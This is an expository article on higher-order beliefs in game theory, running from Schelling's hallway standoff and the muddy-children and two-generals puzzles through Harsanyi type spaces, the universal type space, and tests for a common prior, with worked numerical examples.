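# Higher-order beliefs in games: modelling what agents believe about each other's beliefs, and deciding how deep the model must go

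## What beliefs about beliefs are, and why games need them

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. An agent therefore needs some idea of what the others will do, which depends on what they believe, including what they believe about the agent. A belief about somebody else's belief is a higher-order belief. Writers on surprise attack, price competition and computer networks all needed a way to handle higher-order beliefs.

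The economist Thomas Schelling gave a small case. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book that first came out in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who has one too. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But he may think that the householder means to shoot, and she may think that he thinks so, and either thought is a reason to fire. The payoffs that Schelling uses for a surprise attack between two countries fit the hallway as well:

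| Householder's payoff | Burglar shoots | Burglar holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Householder shoots | 0 | 0.5 |
| Householder holds fire | −0.5 | 1 |

The burglar's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. If the householder believes the burglar will shoot with probability *q*, then shooting is worth 0.5 − 0.5*q* to her and holding fire is worth 1 − 1.5*q*, so she does better to hold fire if *q* is below one half.

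In a variant of Schelling's story, the burglar may be a fugitive, who gains by shooting any witness whatever the householder does, or an ordinary thief with the payoffs in the table. The householder puts the chance of a fugitive at 0.2. If thieves hold fire, her chance of facing a shot is 0.2 and she should hold fire too. But whether a thief holds fire depends on what he thinks she believes about him. If he is sure that she puts the chance of a fugitive at 0.8, he expects her to shoot, because 0.8 is above one half, and so he shoots. If she realises that he misreads her in this way, she has to shoot as well, even though she still thinks he is probably an ordinary thief who would rather leave without shooting. Her choice changes because of what she thinks he thinks she believes, while her own estimate of the chance that he is a fugitive stays at 0.2.

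### The terms, in the hallway

The state of nature is whatever lies outside anyone's mind and affects the payoffs, here whether the burglar is a fugitive. A first-order belief is a probability over the state of nature, such as the householder's 0.2. A second-order belief covers the state of nature and the other agents' first-order beliefs together. For example, the thief knows which kind of burglar he is and is sure that the householder's probability is 0.8. Third-order beliefs also cover the others' second-order beliefs, and so on. An agent's belief hierarchy is the whole sequence. The householder's starts with her 0.2, followed by her certainty that the burglar knows which kind he is, and then by what she thinks he thinks about her 0.2.

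A second-order belief has to cover the facts and the other agent's beliefs together, because separate probabilities for each leave out how the two are related. A firm might think its rival is equally likely to have high or low costs, and equally likely to be nervous or confident about the market. The firm's best price can still depend on how likely a nervous rival is to have low costs. Siniscalchi (2007) gives another reason in *Epistemic Game Theory*. To express the thought "my opponent is rational", a model has to pair each action the opponent might take with a belief that would justify it.

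A best response is an action that does at least as well as any other, given what the agent believes. Holding fire is the householder's best response whenever the householder puts the chance of a shot below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* treats choosing a best response as the ordinary rule for deciding under uncertainty. In a game, the agent is uncertain about other agents' choices as well as about a passive state of nature.

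Two agents have a common prior if both their beliefs come from updating a single probability distribution on their private information. Suppose it is public knowledge that one armed burglar in five is a fugitive. The burglar also knows whether he is a fugitive, and the householder knows nothing more. She therefore assigns probability 0.2 to his being a fugitive. He can work this out, and she can work out that he can, so the misreading that led to gunfire cannot arise.

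Taking account of information here means Bayesian updating, which reweights each possibility by how likely it made the evidence. Suppose 90% of fugitives stand their ground when they hear footsteps on the stairs, but only 15% of thieves do. Of 100 armed burglars, 20 are fugitives, of whom 18 stay, and 80 are thieves, of whom 12 stay. If this burglar stands his ground, the householder's probability that he is a fugitive rises from 0.2 to 18/30, or 0.6.

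A Bayesian equilibrium is a plan for every type of every player in which each type's action is a best response to the others' plans. For now, a type is a label for what a player knows and believes. The burglar has two types, fugitive and thief, and the householder has one. With the prior at one in five, and before any footsteps, there is one equilibrium in which the fugitive shoots while the thief and the householder hold fire. There is another in which everybody shoots, since a person who expects the other to shoot does best to shoot too. Both satisfy the definition, so it does not determine which will be played. Schelling avoided a similar difficulty by assuming that players will jointly hold fire if they both see that this is best for both of them.

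Rationalizable actions are those that survive when one strikes out every action that is never a best response, then looks again at what remains, and repeats. At 0.2 the procedure removes only the fugitive's option of holding fire. At 0.6, with the footsteps and their meaning plain to both sides, it goes further:

1. Holding fire is never a best response for the fugitive, so it goes.
2. The householder now faces a shot with probability at least 0.6, which is above one half, so holding fire goes for her.
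3. The thief can now expect her to shoot for certain, so holding fire goes for him as well.

Each step draws on one more order of belief. The householder has to believe that a fugitive will follow his interest, and the thief has to believe that she believes it. If the burglar is a thief, both get 0, whereas they could have had 1 each if both had been fully informed. *Epistemic Game Theory* (2018), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, notes that such losses are common in Bayesian equilibrium.

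### Common knowledge and a great deal of mutual knowledge

Several of these examples assumed that something was plain to both sides, which requires more than both sides knowing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. The fact is then mutual knowledge, but each student may think that nobody else knows it. If everybody also knows that everybody knows, the fact is second-order mutual knowledge, and higher orders are defined in the same way. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every order. A student can make the fact common knowledge by announcing it to the class.

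A well-known puzzle shows how much a single order of belief can matter. In the version in *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996), some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows if her own forehead is muddy. If *k* children are muddy, everyone answers no the first *k* − 1 times, and the muddy children answer yes the *k*th time.

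When two or more children are muddy, the father's announcement that somebody is muddy tells them something they can all see. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains what the announcement adds, using the case where only Alice and Bob are muddy. Everyone can see mud, so everyone knows that somebody is muddy. But for all Alice knows, her own forehead is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. She therefore does not know that Bob knows. Once the father has spoken she does know it, and she can infer from Bob's first "no" that she is muddy, because if she were clean he would have known at once that he was the muddy one. With *k* muddy children, the fact that somebody is muddy is mutual knowledge of order *k* − 1 before the announcement and no higher, but the children need order *k* to work out that they are muddy. Without the announcement,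 ten muddy children would have only nine orders of mutual knowledge and would answer "no" however many times the father asked.

The muddy children need only finitely many orders of knowledge. Fagin and colleagues contrast them with two generals who will win only if they attack at the same moment, and who communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. When General B receives General A's message, "attack at dawn", A does not know that it arrived. B can send an acknowledgement, but then B does not know whether that arrived. Each delivery adds an order of knowledge, but the next is still missing. Halpern and Moses proved that the generals can attack only when it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking, and that no exchange over such a channel produces that common knowledge. When each agent has finitely many possible internal states, as every real agent does, common knowledge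 amounts to mutual knowledge of some high finite order. The generals cannot reach that order either, so the infinity in the definition of common knowledge is not what stops them.

Replacing "knows" with "is certain" in the definition of common knowledge gives common belief, which can be mistaken because belief, unlike knowledge, does not imply truth. The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969, later called it an unfortunate choice because his analysis concerned belief, which may be false.

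### The regress

Until the 1960s, game theory dealt almost entirely with games of complete information, in which every player knows the rules, including everyone's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, argued that the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress because of an infinite regress.

When two players each know their own payoffs but not the other's, player 1's choice depends on what he expects player 2's payoffs to be and what he expects player 2 to believe about player 1's payoffs, because both affect what player 2 will do. Player 2 also has some idea of how player 1 has estimated player 2's payoffs, and player 1's choice depends on his guess at that idea too. This sequence of beliefs has no natural end, because player 2's choice depends on an equally long sequence of his own. Harsanyi's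 example is two firms competing on price. Each knows its own costs and finances and has some information about its rival's, but does not know how much the rival has found out about it.

Expressed as probabilities, player 1's first-order expectation is a distribution over the payoff functions that player 2 might have. The second-order expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and so on for higher orders. In a game of *n* players, each player needs *n* − 1 first-order expectations and (*n* − 1)² second-order ones, so with five players each needs 4 and 16. A full description of one player therefore seems to need infinitely many beliefs, each more complicated than the last, even when the players lack only some information about payoffs. Harsanyi thought such a model was mathematically possible and credited Robert Aumann with overcoming the technical difficulties, but he objected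 that it would be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

Schelling had met the same obstacle a few years earlier. He tried writing *P*₁ for the probability that the other side really prefers to attack, *P*₂ for the probability that the other side thinks "I" really prefer to, *P*₃ for the next level of belief, and so on. The overall chance of attack would then be 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)… He gave up the formula because each term has to be guessed separately, even when all the earlier ones are known. He wanted a model with a few numbers in it that would produce all the later terms. Harsanyi found a general model of this kind by putting everything private about a player, including beliefs, into the player's type.

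### Three questions inside the regress

The regress runs together three questions that have separate answers, and the steps that follow take them in turn.

One question is about notation, and it is whether an endless hierarchy can be written down in a finite space. Sometimes this is easy. The single sentence "One armed burglar in five is a fugitive, the burglar knows which kind he is, and all this is common knowledge" fixes every belief of every order that the two people in the hallway hold about whether the burglar is a fugitive. It is harder to work out whether descriptions of this kind can express every hierarchy that makes sense. If they leave some out, a modeller who uses them makes an assumption about beliefs, possibly without noticing.

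Schelling concluded that the later orders need not change what anyone does in the hallway. If both people know how likely each is to shoot out of sheer preference, either those likelihoods are high enough to make one of them fire, and hence both, or they are too low and neither has anything further to fear. Second and higher fears are superfluous either way. Among the muddy children, by contrast, what each child does depends on the *k*th order. Schelling's conclusion also depends on his premise that the basic likelihoods are fully visible to both players. Otherwise, he said, he would have to specify what each guesses about them, what each guesses the other guesses, and so on. He can leave the higher orders out of his calculation because the premise already fixes them all. They matter again when the householder believes that the thief is misreading her.

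How many orders of belief people actually reason through is an empirical question. Schelling remarked that a player who has to estimate every term separately can have only as many terms as time and "intellectual stamina" allow. Yet the standard theory models players as if their depth of reasoning were infinite, as Kets (2014) points out in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*. Lewis offered a partial defence by distinguishing what people actually believe from what they have reason to believe. An endless series of reasons is harmless because nobody has to have thought them through. That may be enough to explain what makes something a convention, but it is less useful for predicting behaviour. For example, ten muddy children who can each follow the argument through only three orders will still answer no at the tenth question, even though they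 have every reason to answer yes.

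## Writing an endless hierarchy of beliefs as a set of types

A modeller can write an endless hierarchy of beliefs in a finite space by specifying beliefs about types instead of beliefs about beliefs. Harsanyi lists each agent's possible types and gives each type one joint probability distribution over the state of nature and the other agents' types. The types start as labels, and the beliefs of each order then follow in turn from the distributions. This avoids circularity even though Ann's types are beliefs about Bob's types and vice versa.

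With two agents, let θ stand for a state of nature, *t* for a type of one agent and *u* for a type of the other. The modeller supplies π(*t*)(θ, *u*), the probability that an agent of type *t* gives to the state being θ and the other agent being of type *u*. Bach and Perea (2023), in *Structure-preserving transformations of epistemic models*, write out the recursion for finite lists of types. In their version the basic uncertainty is about the other players' choices. With states of nature in that place, it runs:

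- First order: *b*¹(*t*)(θ) = the sum of π(*t*)(θ, *u*) over all *u*.
- Order *n*: *b*ⁿ(*t*)(θ, *h*) = the sum of π(*t*)(θ, *u*) over those *u* whose beliefs of orders 1 to *n* − 1 are *h*.

The first line adds up probability over the other agent's types to get the probability of each state. The second groups those types by the beliefs already computed for them and adds up the probability in each group. Each order of belief depends only on the orders below it.

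### Ann and Bob

Suppose the state is good or bad with probability 1/2 each. Ann and Bob each get a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and the signals are independent given the state. Each agent has two types, one for each signal.

If Ann's signal is good, she gives 0.8 to the good state. In the good state Bob's signal is good with probability 0.8, so she gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to "the state is good and so is Bob's signal". The other entries follow in the same way:

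| Ann, after a good signal | Bob's signal is good | Bob's signal is bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State good | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| State bad | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1 |

Ann's type with a bad signal is her type with a good signal, with "good" and "bad" swapped throughout. Bob's two types are the same as Ann's, with the names exchanged. The whole model therefore has four types with four probabilities each, or sixteen numbers.

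Ann's first-order belief, shown in the right-hand column, puts 0.8 on good. Her second-order belief pairs the state with Bob's first-order belief, which is 0.8 on good if his signal is good and 0.2 if it is bad. She gives 0.64 to "good, and Bob's belief in good is 0.8", 0.16 to "good, and his belief is 0.2", and so on through the table. Her expectation of his belief is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608. The top left cell is 0.64 rather than the product of its totals, 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.544, because Bob's signal tends to be good when the state is good.

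Her third-order belief has the same four probabilities, attached to longer descriptions. For instance, she gives 0.64 to "the state is good, Bob gives 0.8 to good, and Bob has the second-order belief of somebody with a good signal". The same holds at order 50, and the modeller does not need to supply a new number at any order.

The expectations are easier to follow than the full distributions. Write *x*₁ for the belief in good of an agent with a good signal, *x*₂ for that agent's expectation of the other's belief, *x*₃ for the expectation of the other's expectation, and so on. By symmetry an agent with a bad signal has 1 − *x*ₙ at each order, so

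*x*ₙ₊₁ = 0.68*x*ₙ + 0.32(1 − *x*ₙ) = 0.32 + 0.36*x*ₙ.

Starting from 0.8, this gives 0.608, 0.539 and then 0.514. The nth term is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.36ⁿ⁻¹, which tends to the prior probability of one half.

Many game theorists start from possible worlds instead of types. The example here has eight worlds, one for each combination of the state and the two signals, and Ann cannot tell apart the four in which her own signal is good. Their prior probabilities are 0.32, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.08, which add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the probabilities in the table. Bach and Perea convert any finite model of this kind into a type space in the same way. Each set of worlds that an agent cannot tell apart becomes a type, and the agent's prior, conditional on that set, becomes the type's belief. They proved that this conversion preserves every belief of every order.

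Agents may have different priors, in which case types can describe mistaken beliefs. In Bach and Perea's example, Alice's prior over three worlds is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, while Bob's is 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Alice cannot tell the first world from the second, and Bob cannot tell the second from the third. In the second world, Alice assigns probability 5/7 to being in the second world, where Bob would be certain that they were in the third. She therefore assigns probability 5/7 to Bob being wrong about her beliefs. Two types for each agent are enough to represent this.

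### The space of all hierarchies

The recursion goes from types to hierarchies, but a modeller might also start with a hierarchy and want to know whether some type generates it. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, showed that under suitable conditions some type does, and that one very large type space contains every hierarchy. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a shorter construction in 1993, which Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, sets out for two agents. Below, Θ is the set of states of nature and Δ(*X*) is the set of all probability distributions over *X*.

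1. Let *X*₀ = Θ, *X*₁ = *X*₀ × Δ(*X*₀), and in general *X*ₖ = *X*ₖ₋₁ × Δ(*X*ₖ₋₁). A point of *X*₁ is a state together with a first-order belief of the other agent. An agent's first-order belief is a member of Δ(*X*₀), the second-order belief a member of Δ(*X*₁), and so on. Let *T*⁰ be the set of all sequences with one belief of each order, whether or not they make sense together.

2. Keep only the coherent sequences, and let *T*¹ be the set of them. Coherence means that if one takes the belief of order *n* and ignores its top layer, what remains is the belief of order *n* − 1. Ann's second-order belief gives 0.64 + 0.16 to the good state, which agrees with her first-order 0.8. If it gave 0.7, her sequence would be incoherent. The agent's certainty about its own beliefs needs no separate step, because each order describes only the other agent's.

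3. Combine the orders. By a theorem of Kolmogorov's, a coherent sequence of distributions over longer and longer lists fixes exactly one distribution over the infinite list. A member of *T*¹ therefore amounts to a single belief over Θ × *T*⁰, that is, over the state and the other agent's entire sequence.

4. Impose common certainty of coherence. Step 3 leaves a gap, because *T*⁰ still contains incoherent sequences. Ann may be coherent herself and yet think that Bob's second-order belief contradicts his first. So let *T*² contain the coherent sequences that are certain the other agent's sequence is in *T*¹, let *T*³ contain those that are certain it is in *T*², and so on. *T*\* is what remains after all these steps.

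5. *T*\* now matches Δ(Θ × *T*\*) exactly. Each hierarchy in *T*\* corresponds to one belief over the state and the other agent's hierarchies in *T*\*, and each such belief corresponds to one hierarchy. The match is also continuous in both directions.

After step 5, a hierarchy can serve as a type because it is a belief about states and hierarchies. *T*\* is the universal type space. Any other type space that meets the same conditions maps into it, with the recursion taking each type to its hierarchy. The image is a belief-closed subset of *T*\*, meaning that no type in it gives positive probability to anything outside it. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) adapts the construction to large populations, where each agent's hierarchy concerns the distribution of hierarchies in the population rather than the beliefs of particular opponents.

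Different types can have the same hierarchy of beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the state is good exactly when the coins match. Each agent has two types, one for heads and one for tails. Whichever way their own coin lands, Ann and Bob each assign probability 1/2 to the good state, and both know this. All four types therefore have the same hierarchy, so each agent's two types become one in the universal space.

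Whether the merger loses anything depends on the solution concept. Suppose each agent calls heads or tails, and both win if their calls match in the good state or differ in the bad one. With the coins in the model, there is a Bayesian equilibrium in which each agent calls their own coin and they always win. After the merger, each agent has only one type, so their calls cannot vary with the state and they win half the time. One version of rationalizability, called interim correlated rationalizability, avoids this dependence on the coins. It lets an agent believe that the others' actions are correlated with the state in any way that the agent's beliefs about their types allow. *Strategic Type Spaces* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) cites a 2007 result by Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris that two types have the same rationalizable actions of this kind in every game if and only if they have the same hierarchy.

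### When the construction needs topology

Step 3 requires the set of states to be well behaved. Mertens and Zamir assumed that it is compact, like a finite set or a closed interval. Brandenburger and Dekel assumed that it is a Polish space, which has a complete notion of distance and a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every other point. Finite sets, the real line and the set of all lists of *n* real numbers are Polish, so a model whose state is a category, a number or a vector meets their condition.

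Without any topological condition, an agent's beliefs can be coherent at every order and still not form a type. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, built an example from a shrinking sequence of subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. The subsets are so irregular that each has outer length 1 even though no number belongs to all of them. For every *n*, there is a probability distribution for a number drawn from the *n*th subset, and hence from all the larger ones before it. These distributions agree with each other, but they have no limit, because a number drawn from the limit would have to belong to every subset.

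Turning this into beliefs was harder, because the modeller cannot freely choose the spaces of beliefs once the states are fixed. Heifetz and Samet read a sequence *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … as "the state is *s*₀, Ann is certain that it is *s*₁, Ann is certain that Bob is certain that it is *s*₂", and so on. Bob then has coherent beliefs about the first *n* terms for every *n*, but no probability distribution over the state and Ann's complete hierarchies agrees with all of them. Since a type is such a distribution, no type in any type space has Bob's beliefs.

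Countable additivity fails, which is the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up. Bob's finite-order beliefs still define probabilities that add up over finitely many events. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* (Meier, 2006) allows beliefs of this weaker kind and finds that a universal type space exists under certain measurability conditions, but none exists if every subset has to count as an event.

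With ordinary probabilities, Heifetz and Samet had already proved in a companion paper that a universal type space exists for any measurable set of states. This space can exclude some coherent hierarchies. To find it, one deletes the hierarchies that have no limit belief, then those in which the agent is not certain that the other agents' hierarchies have survived, and repeats. The deletions may have to continue beyond every finite round.

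*Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (Pintér, 2008) disputes Heifetz and Samet's counterexample. Pintér defines hierarchies using only measurable events and argues that every hierarchy so defined is a type. He claims that their hierarchy falls outside this definition because it relies on a set that is not an event. He also objects to how they regroup the factors of an infinite product. According to Gossner and Veiel, whether every hierarchy is a type depends on how hierarchies are defined. The dispute does not affect models with finitely many states.

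Measurability is again a problem when agents have infinitely many strategies, even if all the spaces are Polish. In a finite game, a strategy is rationalizable exactly when some type can justify it while believing in everybody's rationality at every order. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) shows that with arbitrary bounded payoffs, this equivalence depends on the axioms of set theory. If the continuum hypothesis holds, some game has a rationalizable strategy that no type can justify in this way. The equivalence always holds when payoffs are bounded and continuous.

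### Testing whether a type space is rich enough

Many type spaces lie between the universal space and a list of four types, and comparing each with the set of all hierarchies would be laborious. Completeness is a test that uses only the type space. A type space is complete if every possible belief over the state and the other agent's types belongs to some type. With two or more states, no finite list of types is complete, because it contains only finitely many beliefs and the probability of "good" alone can take a continuum of values.

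*Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (De Vito, 2023) extends a theorem that Amanda Friedenberg published in 2010 about which hierarchies a complete type space contains. If the type sets are compact and beliefs vary continuously with the type, a complete type space contains every hierarchy. If the type sets meet only the much weaker condition of being continuous images of Polish spaces, it contains every possible set of beliefs up to any finite order, but it may miss some infinite hierarchies. Friedenberg and Jerome Keisler have constructed a complete type space that does miss some. De Vito's extension covers agents who hold a separate belief under each of several hypotheses, as players need to when they move in turn and may see something they had thought impossible.

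Rich type spaces bring back the complexity Harsanyi had objected to. *Data as Commodity* (2025), which applies game theory to the pricing of information, describes the universal space as "the correct general answer, and it is useless for computation". However, Mertens and Zamir's paper also shows that models with finitely many states of the world can approximate any such game. Lipman (2003), in *Supplemental Notes for "Finite Order Implications of Common Priors"*, explains that, in this sense of approximation, a finite model can come as close as one likes to a given hierarchy up to any chosen order, but may be far off beyond that order.

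### What a short list of types assumes

Heifetz and Samet observe that working in a small type space loses no generality, because everything said about its types remains true of the same hierarchies in the universal space. This is correct for the hierarchies the small space contains, but the space also excludes others, and every agent in the model is certain that the excluded hierarchies do not occur, certain that the other agents are certain of this, and so on. The universal space excludes only incoherent hierarchies. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, a 2026 paper on designing rules for agents with private information, accordingly uses the choice of type space to set how much ambiguity about beliefs the designer faces, with the universal space representing the most.

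In the example, the list makes it common belief that both signals are right 80% of the time. The modeller may have meant to assume only that this is true, or that Ann and Bob each think so. A real Ann who assigns probability 0.8 to the good state might suspect that Bob distrusts her signal, but no type on the list has that suspicion.

Two checks reveal such assumptions. One uses the smallest belief-closed set around the actual situation, which Lipman defines for any state of the world. The modeller starts with the actual state and types, adds every combination of state and types to which somebody there gives positive probability, and repeats this for each new combination until nothing new appears. Any statement that holds throughout the resulting set is common belief, because every type in the set is certain of it and gives positive probability only to combinations in the set. For Ann and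 Bob, the procedure returns all eight worlds. Bob's expectation of Ann's belief is either 0.608 or 0.392 in every one of them, so a modeller who uses the four types assumes it is common belief that the expectation has one of these two values.

The other check finds how many orders of belief determine the rest. It groups each agent's types by first-order belief, then splits the groups by second-order belief, and continues until an order splits no group for either agent. No later order will split any, since each order is computed from the groups of the one before. If a two-agent model has *N* types in total, the splitting ends by order *N* − 2, because the agents start with one group each and every order that splits a group adds at least one more. With Ann and Bob, it ends at the first order. Knowing that Ann assigns probability 0.8 to the good state is enough to work out all her other beliefs,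 but only because the list contains no other type of Ann with that first-order belief.

Suppose the modeller wants to add a type of Ann who thinks Bob may distrust her signal. Using a method from one of Gossner and Veiel's proofs, the modeller can keep the old types and their beliefs unchanged and add new types with beliefs about the old ones. Because the beliefs don't have to come from a common prior, the modeller can choose each new one separately.

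We can add two doubting types of Bob, one for each signal. They trust Bob's signal as before but think that Ann's is pure noise and that she mistakenly relies on it. After a good signal, a doubting Bob gives probability 0.4 to each combination of the good state with one of Ann's two original types, and 0.1 to each combination with the bad state. He still gives the good state probability 0.8, but his expectation of Ann's belief is 0.5 instead of 0.608. We can also add a suspicious type of Ann with a good signal. She has the same beliefs as the original Ann about the state and Bob's signal, but whatever his signal is, she gives probability 0.25 to his being a doubter.

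| Ann, after a good signal | Her belief in good | Her expectation of Bob's belief | Her expectation of Bob's expectation of her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 0.8 | 0.608 | 0.539 |
| Suspicious type | 0.8 | 0.608 | 0.529 |

The two Anns have the same first- and second-order beliefs but different third-order beliefs, so a modeller who measured only the first two orders could not tell which Ann was the real one.

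Every type of Bob on the enlarged list is certain that Ann is one of her two original types, so it is common belief that Bob does not suspect her suspicion. Adding a type of Bob who does suspect it would change beliefs at the fourth order, but a similar assumption would remain at a higher order. A rule can add infinitely many types at once, as in an example of Oyama's that resembles the generals and their messenger. Each agent's types are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each type gives positive probability to at most two neighbouring types of the other agent. A single parameter, the probability ε that a message is lost, determines all the beliefs. Even with infinitely many types, ε is common knowledge, because the same ε appears in every type's beliefs.

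## Testing whether beliefs could come from a common prior

A modeller can give each type any beliefs, so the beliefs in a model may not come from a common prior. Several of the best-known theorems about higher-order beliefs require one. In *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, Samet (1998) asked how to tell from agents' present beliefs alone whether they have a common prior. Four tests can determine this, and they agree in any finite model where every agent always gives the actual world positive probability.

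Agents' beliefs can be consistent with a common prior even if the agents actually started with different priors. *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman 2012) gives an example with eight possible worlds. One player initially assigns probability 1/9 to each of the first six worlds and 1/6 to each of the last two. The other assigns 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. The first player then learns whether the true world is among the first three, the next three or the last two, and the second learns whether it is among the first four or the last four. Each player now considers the remaining worlds equally likely, just as if both had started with 1/8 on every world.

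Ann and Bob's beliefs fail the test if Bob starts from a prior of 2/3 on the good state while Ann starts from 1/2, with signals that are still right 80% of the time. Ann's beliefs are unchanged, but Bob's belief in the good state is now 8/9 after a good signal and 1/3 after a bad one. All of this is common knowledge between them.

### Solving for the prior

An agent's prior is an average of the agent's types, weighted by the prior probability of each type. Samet (1998) observed in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* that, conversely, any weights that add up to 1 give a possible prior. Ann and Bob have a common prior if some weights on her types and some weights on his produce the same distribution over worlds.

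Let *a* be the weight on Ann's type with a good signal and *b* the weight on Bob's. Two of the eight worlds are enough to settle the question:

| World | Ann's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| State good, both signals good | 0.64 | 0.711 |
| State bad, both signals good | 0.04 | 0.022 |

A common prior requires 0.64*a* = 0.711*b* and 0.04*a* = 0.022*b*. The first equation makes *a* about 1.11 times *b*, and the second makes it about 0.56 times *b*, so *a* and *b* must both be zero. The equations for the other worlds then force the remaining weights to zero, so no common prior exists. When Bob's prior is also 1/2, his column is the same as Ann's, and a weight of one half on every type solves all the equations.

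With more agents, it is easier to represent each agent's beliefs as a matrix *M*, where each world has a row holding the probabilities the agent assigns when that world is the actual one. Samet shows that a distribution *p* is a prior for the agent exactly when *pM* = *p*. This means that if we draw a world from *p* and then draw again from the agent's beliefs at that world, the second draw also has distribution *p*. A common prior satisfies this equation for every agent's matrix. Since the equations are linear, a standard linear-programming routine either finds a common prior or shows that there is none.

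### Comparing ratios around a cycle

Neither Ann nor Bob can tell the two worlds in the table apart. Ann thinks the first is 16 times as likely as the second, and Bob thinks it is 32 times as likely. Under a common prior, both ratios would equal the ratio of the two worlds' prior probabilities, so they could not differ.

The same idea works for longer routes. A route is a series of steps, each between two worlds that some agent cannot tell apart. Each step has a factor, which is that agent's probability for the new world divided by the agent's probability for the old one. A common prior exists exactly when the factors multiply to 1 along every closed route, meaning one that returns to its starting point. If there is a common prior, each factor is a ratio of prior probabilities, and these cancel around a closed route. If every closed route gives 1, the modeller can build the prior by giving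 one world a weight of 1 and each other world the product along any route to it, then scaling the weights to add up to 1. Harsanyi used a condition of this kind for his type spaces, and Hellman and Samet give a short proof for the general case.

Ann's and Bob's beliefs conflict even if one ignores the state and looks only at what they believe about each other's signals. Starting from two good signals, a route through all four combinations has these factors:

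- Ann has a good signal, and Bob's changes from good to bad: 0.32/0.68.
- Bob has a bad signal, and Ann's changes from good to bad: 0.6/0.4.
- Ann has a bad signal, and Bob's changes back to good: 0.32/0.68.
- Bob has a good signal, and Ann's changes back to good: 0.733/0.267.

The product is about 0.913. A modeller who wants to repair the list can see from the factors which beliefs conflict, while solving the linear equations would show only that no solution exists.

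### Iterating expectations

Samet's own test uses only questions about expectations. In his example, someone asks Eve what return she expects on a stock, then asks Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, then asks Eve what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. A second series starts with Adam. Samet proved that each series converges and that its limit is common knowledge. A common prior exists if and only if, for every quantity, the limit is the same regardless of the order of the players. That limit is then the quantity's expectation under the prior, so the test also identifies the prior.

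For Ann and Bob the quantity is the probability that the state is good. With a shared prior of 1/2, both series are the earlier one, 0.8, 0.608, 0.539 and so on, and tend to 0.5. With Bob's prior at 2/3, the two series separate. Each cell gives the expectation after a good signal and then after a bad one:

| Step | Ann's expectation innermost | Bob's expectation innermost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: 0.800, 0.200 | Bob: 0.889, 0.333 |
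| 2 | Bob: 0.640, 0.440 | Ann: 0.711, 0.511 |
| 3 | Ann: 0.576, 0.504 | Bob: 0.658, 0.591 |
| 4 | Bob: 0.557, 0.533 | Ann: 0.636, 0.612 |
| Limit | 0.545 | 0.626 |

The limits differ, so there is no common prior.

The series converge because each answer is an average of the possible answers at the previous step. Each time Ann answers, the gap between the two columns shrinks to 36% of its size, and each time Bob answers, it shrinks to a third. If a common prior exists, taking an agent's expectation never changes a quantity's average under that prior, so every series must converge to that average.

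Golub and Morris (2017) point out in *Higher-Order Expectations* that, with two agents, the limit depends only on whose expectation is innermost. They also show why asking only about the state of nature isn't enough. Suppose Ann and Bob share the prior of 1/2, but Bob thinks his own signal is right 90% of the time while Ann thinks Bob's signal is right 80% of the time. Good and bad are symmetric, so both series for "the state is good" tend to 0.5. Yet when both signals are good, the odds on the good state are 16 to 1 for Ann and 36 to 1 for Bob. The disagreement appears in the series for "the state is good and both signals are good", which tend to 0.32 and 0.36. Samet notes that running the test once for each possible world is enough.

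The theorem also needs every agent to give the actual world positive probability. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a type 1 and a type 2. Each type of Ann is certain that Bob's number matches hers, and each type of Bob is certain that Ann's number differs from his. The iterated expectations about whether Ann is type 1 then alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Di Tillio's *Iterated Expectations with Common Beliefs* shows that the test still works when agents can be certain of something false, provided that the expectations converge and common belief replaces common knowledge.

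### Looking for a bet

A bet specifies what each agent receives or pays in each world, with the payments in each world adding up to zero. It is agreeable if, in every world, every agent's expected gain is positive. A finite model has a common prior exactly when it has no agreeable bet. Hellman credits the result to Stephen Morris for finite models, to Yossi Feinberg for a wider class that includes some infinite ones, and to Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring for two agents.

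Ann and Bob can make such a bet by agreeing to compare signals later and to call the bet off if the signals match. If the signals differ, Bob pays Ann 3 in the bad state and Ann pays Bob 2 in the good state. Differing signals cancel out, so Ann returns to her prior of 1/2 and expects to gain 0.5, while Bob returns to his prior of 2/3 and expects to gain 1/3. Before they compare, each thinks the signals may differ, so Ann expects to gain 0.16 whatever her signal, and Bob expects to gain 0.089 after a good signal and 0.133 after a bad one. It is common knowledge that both expect to gain.

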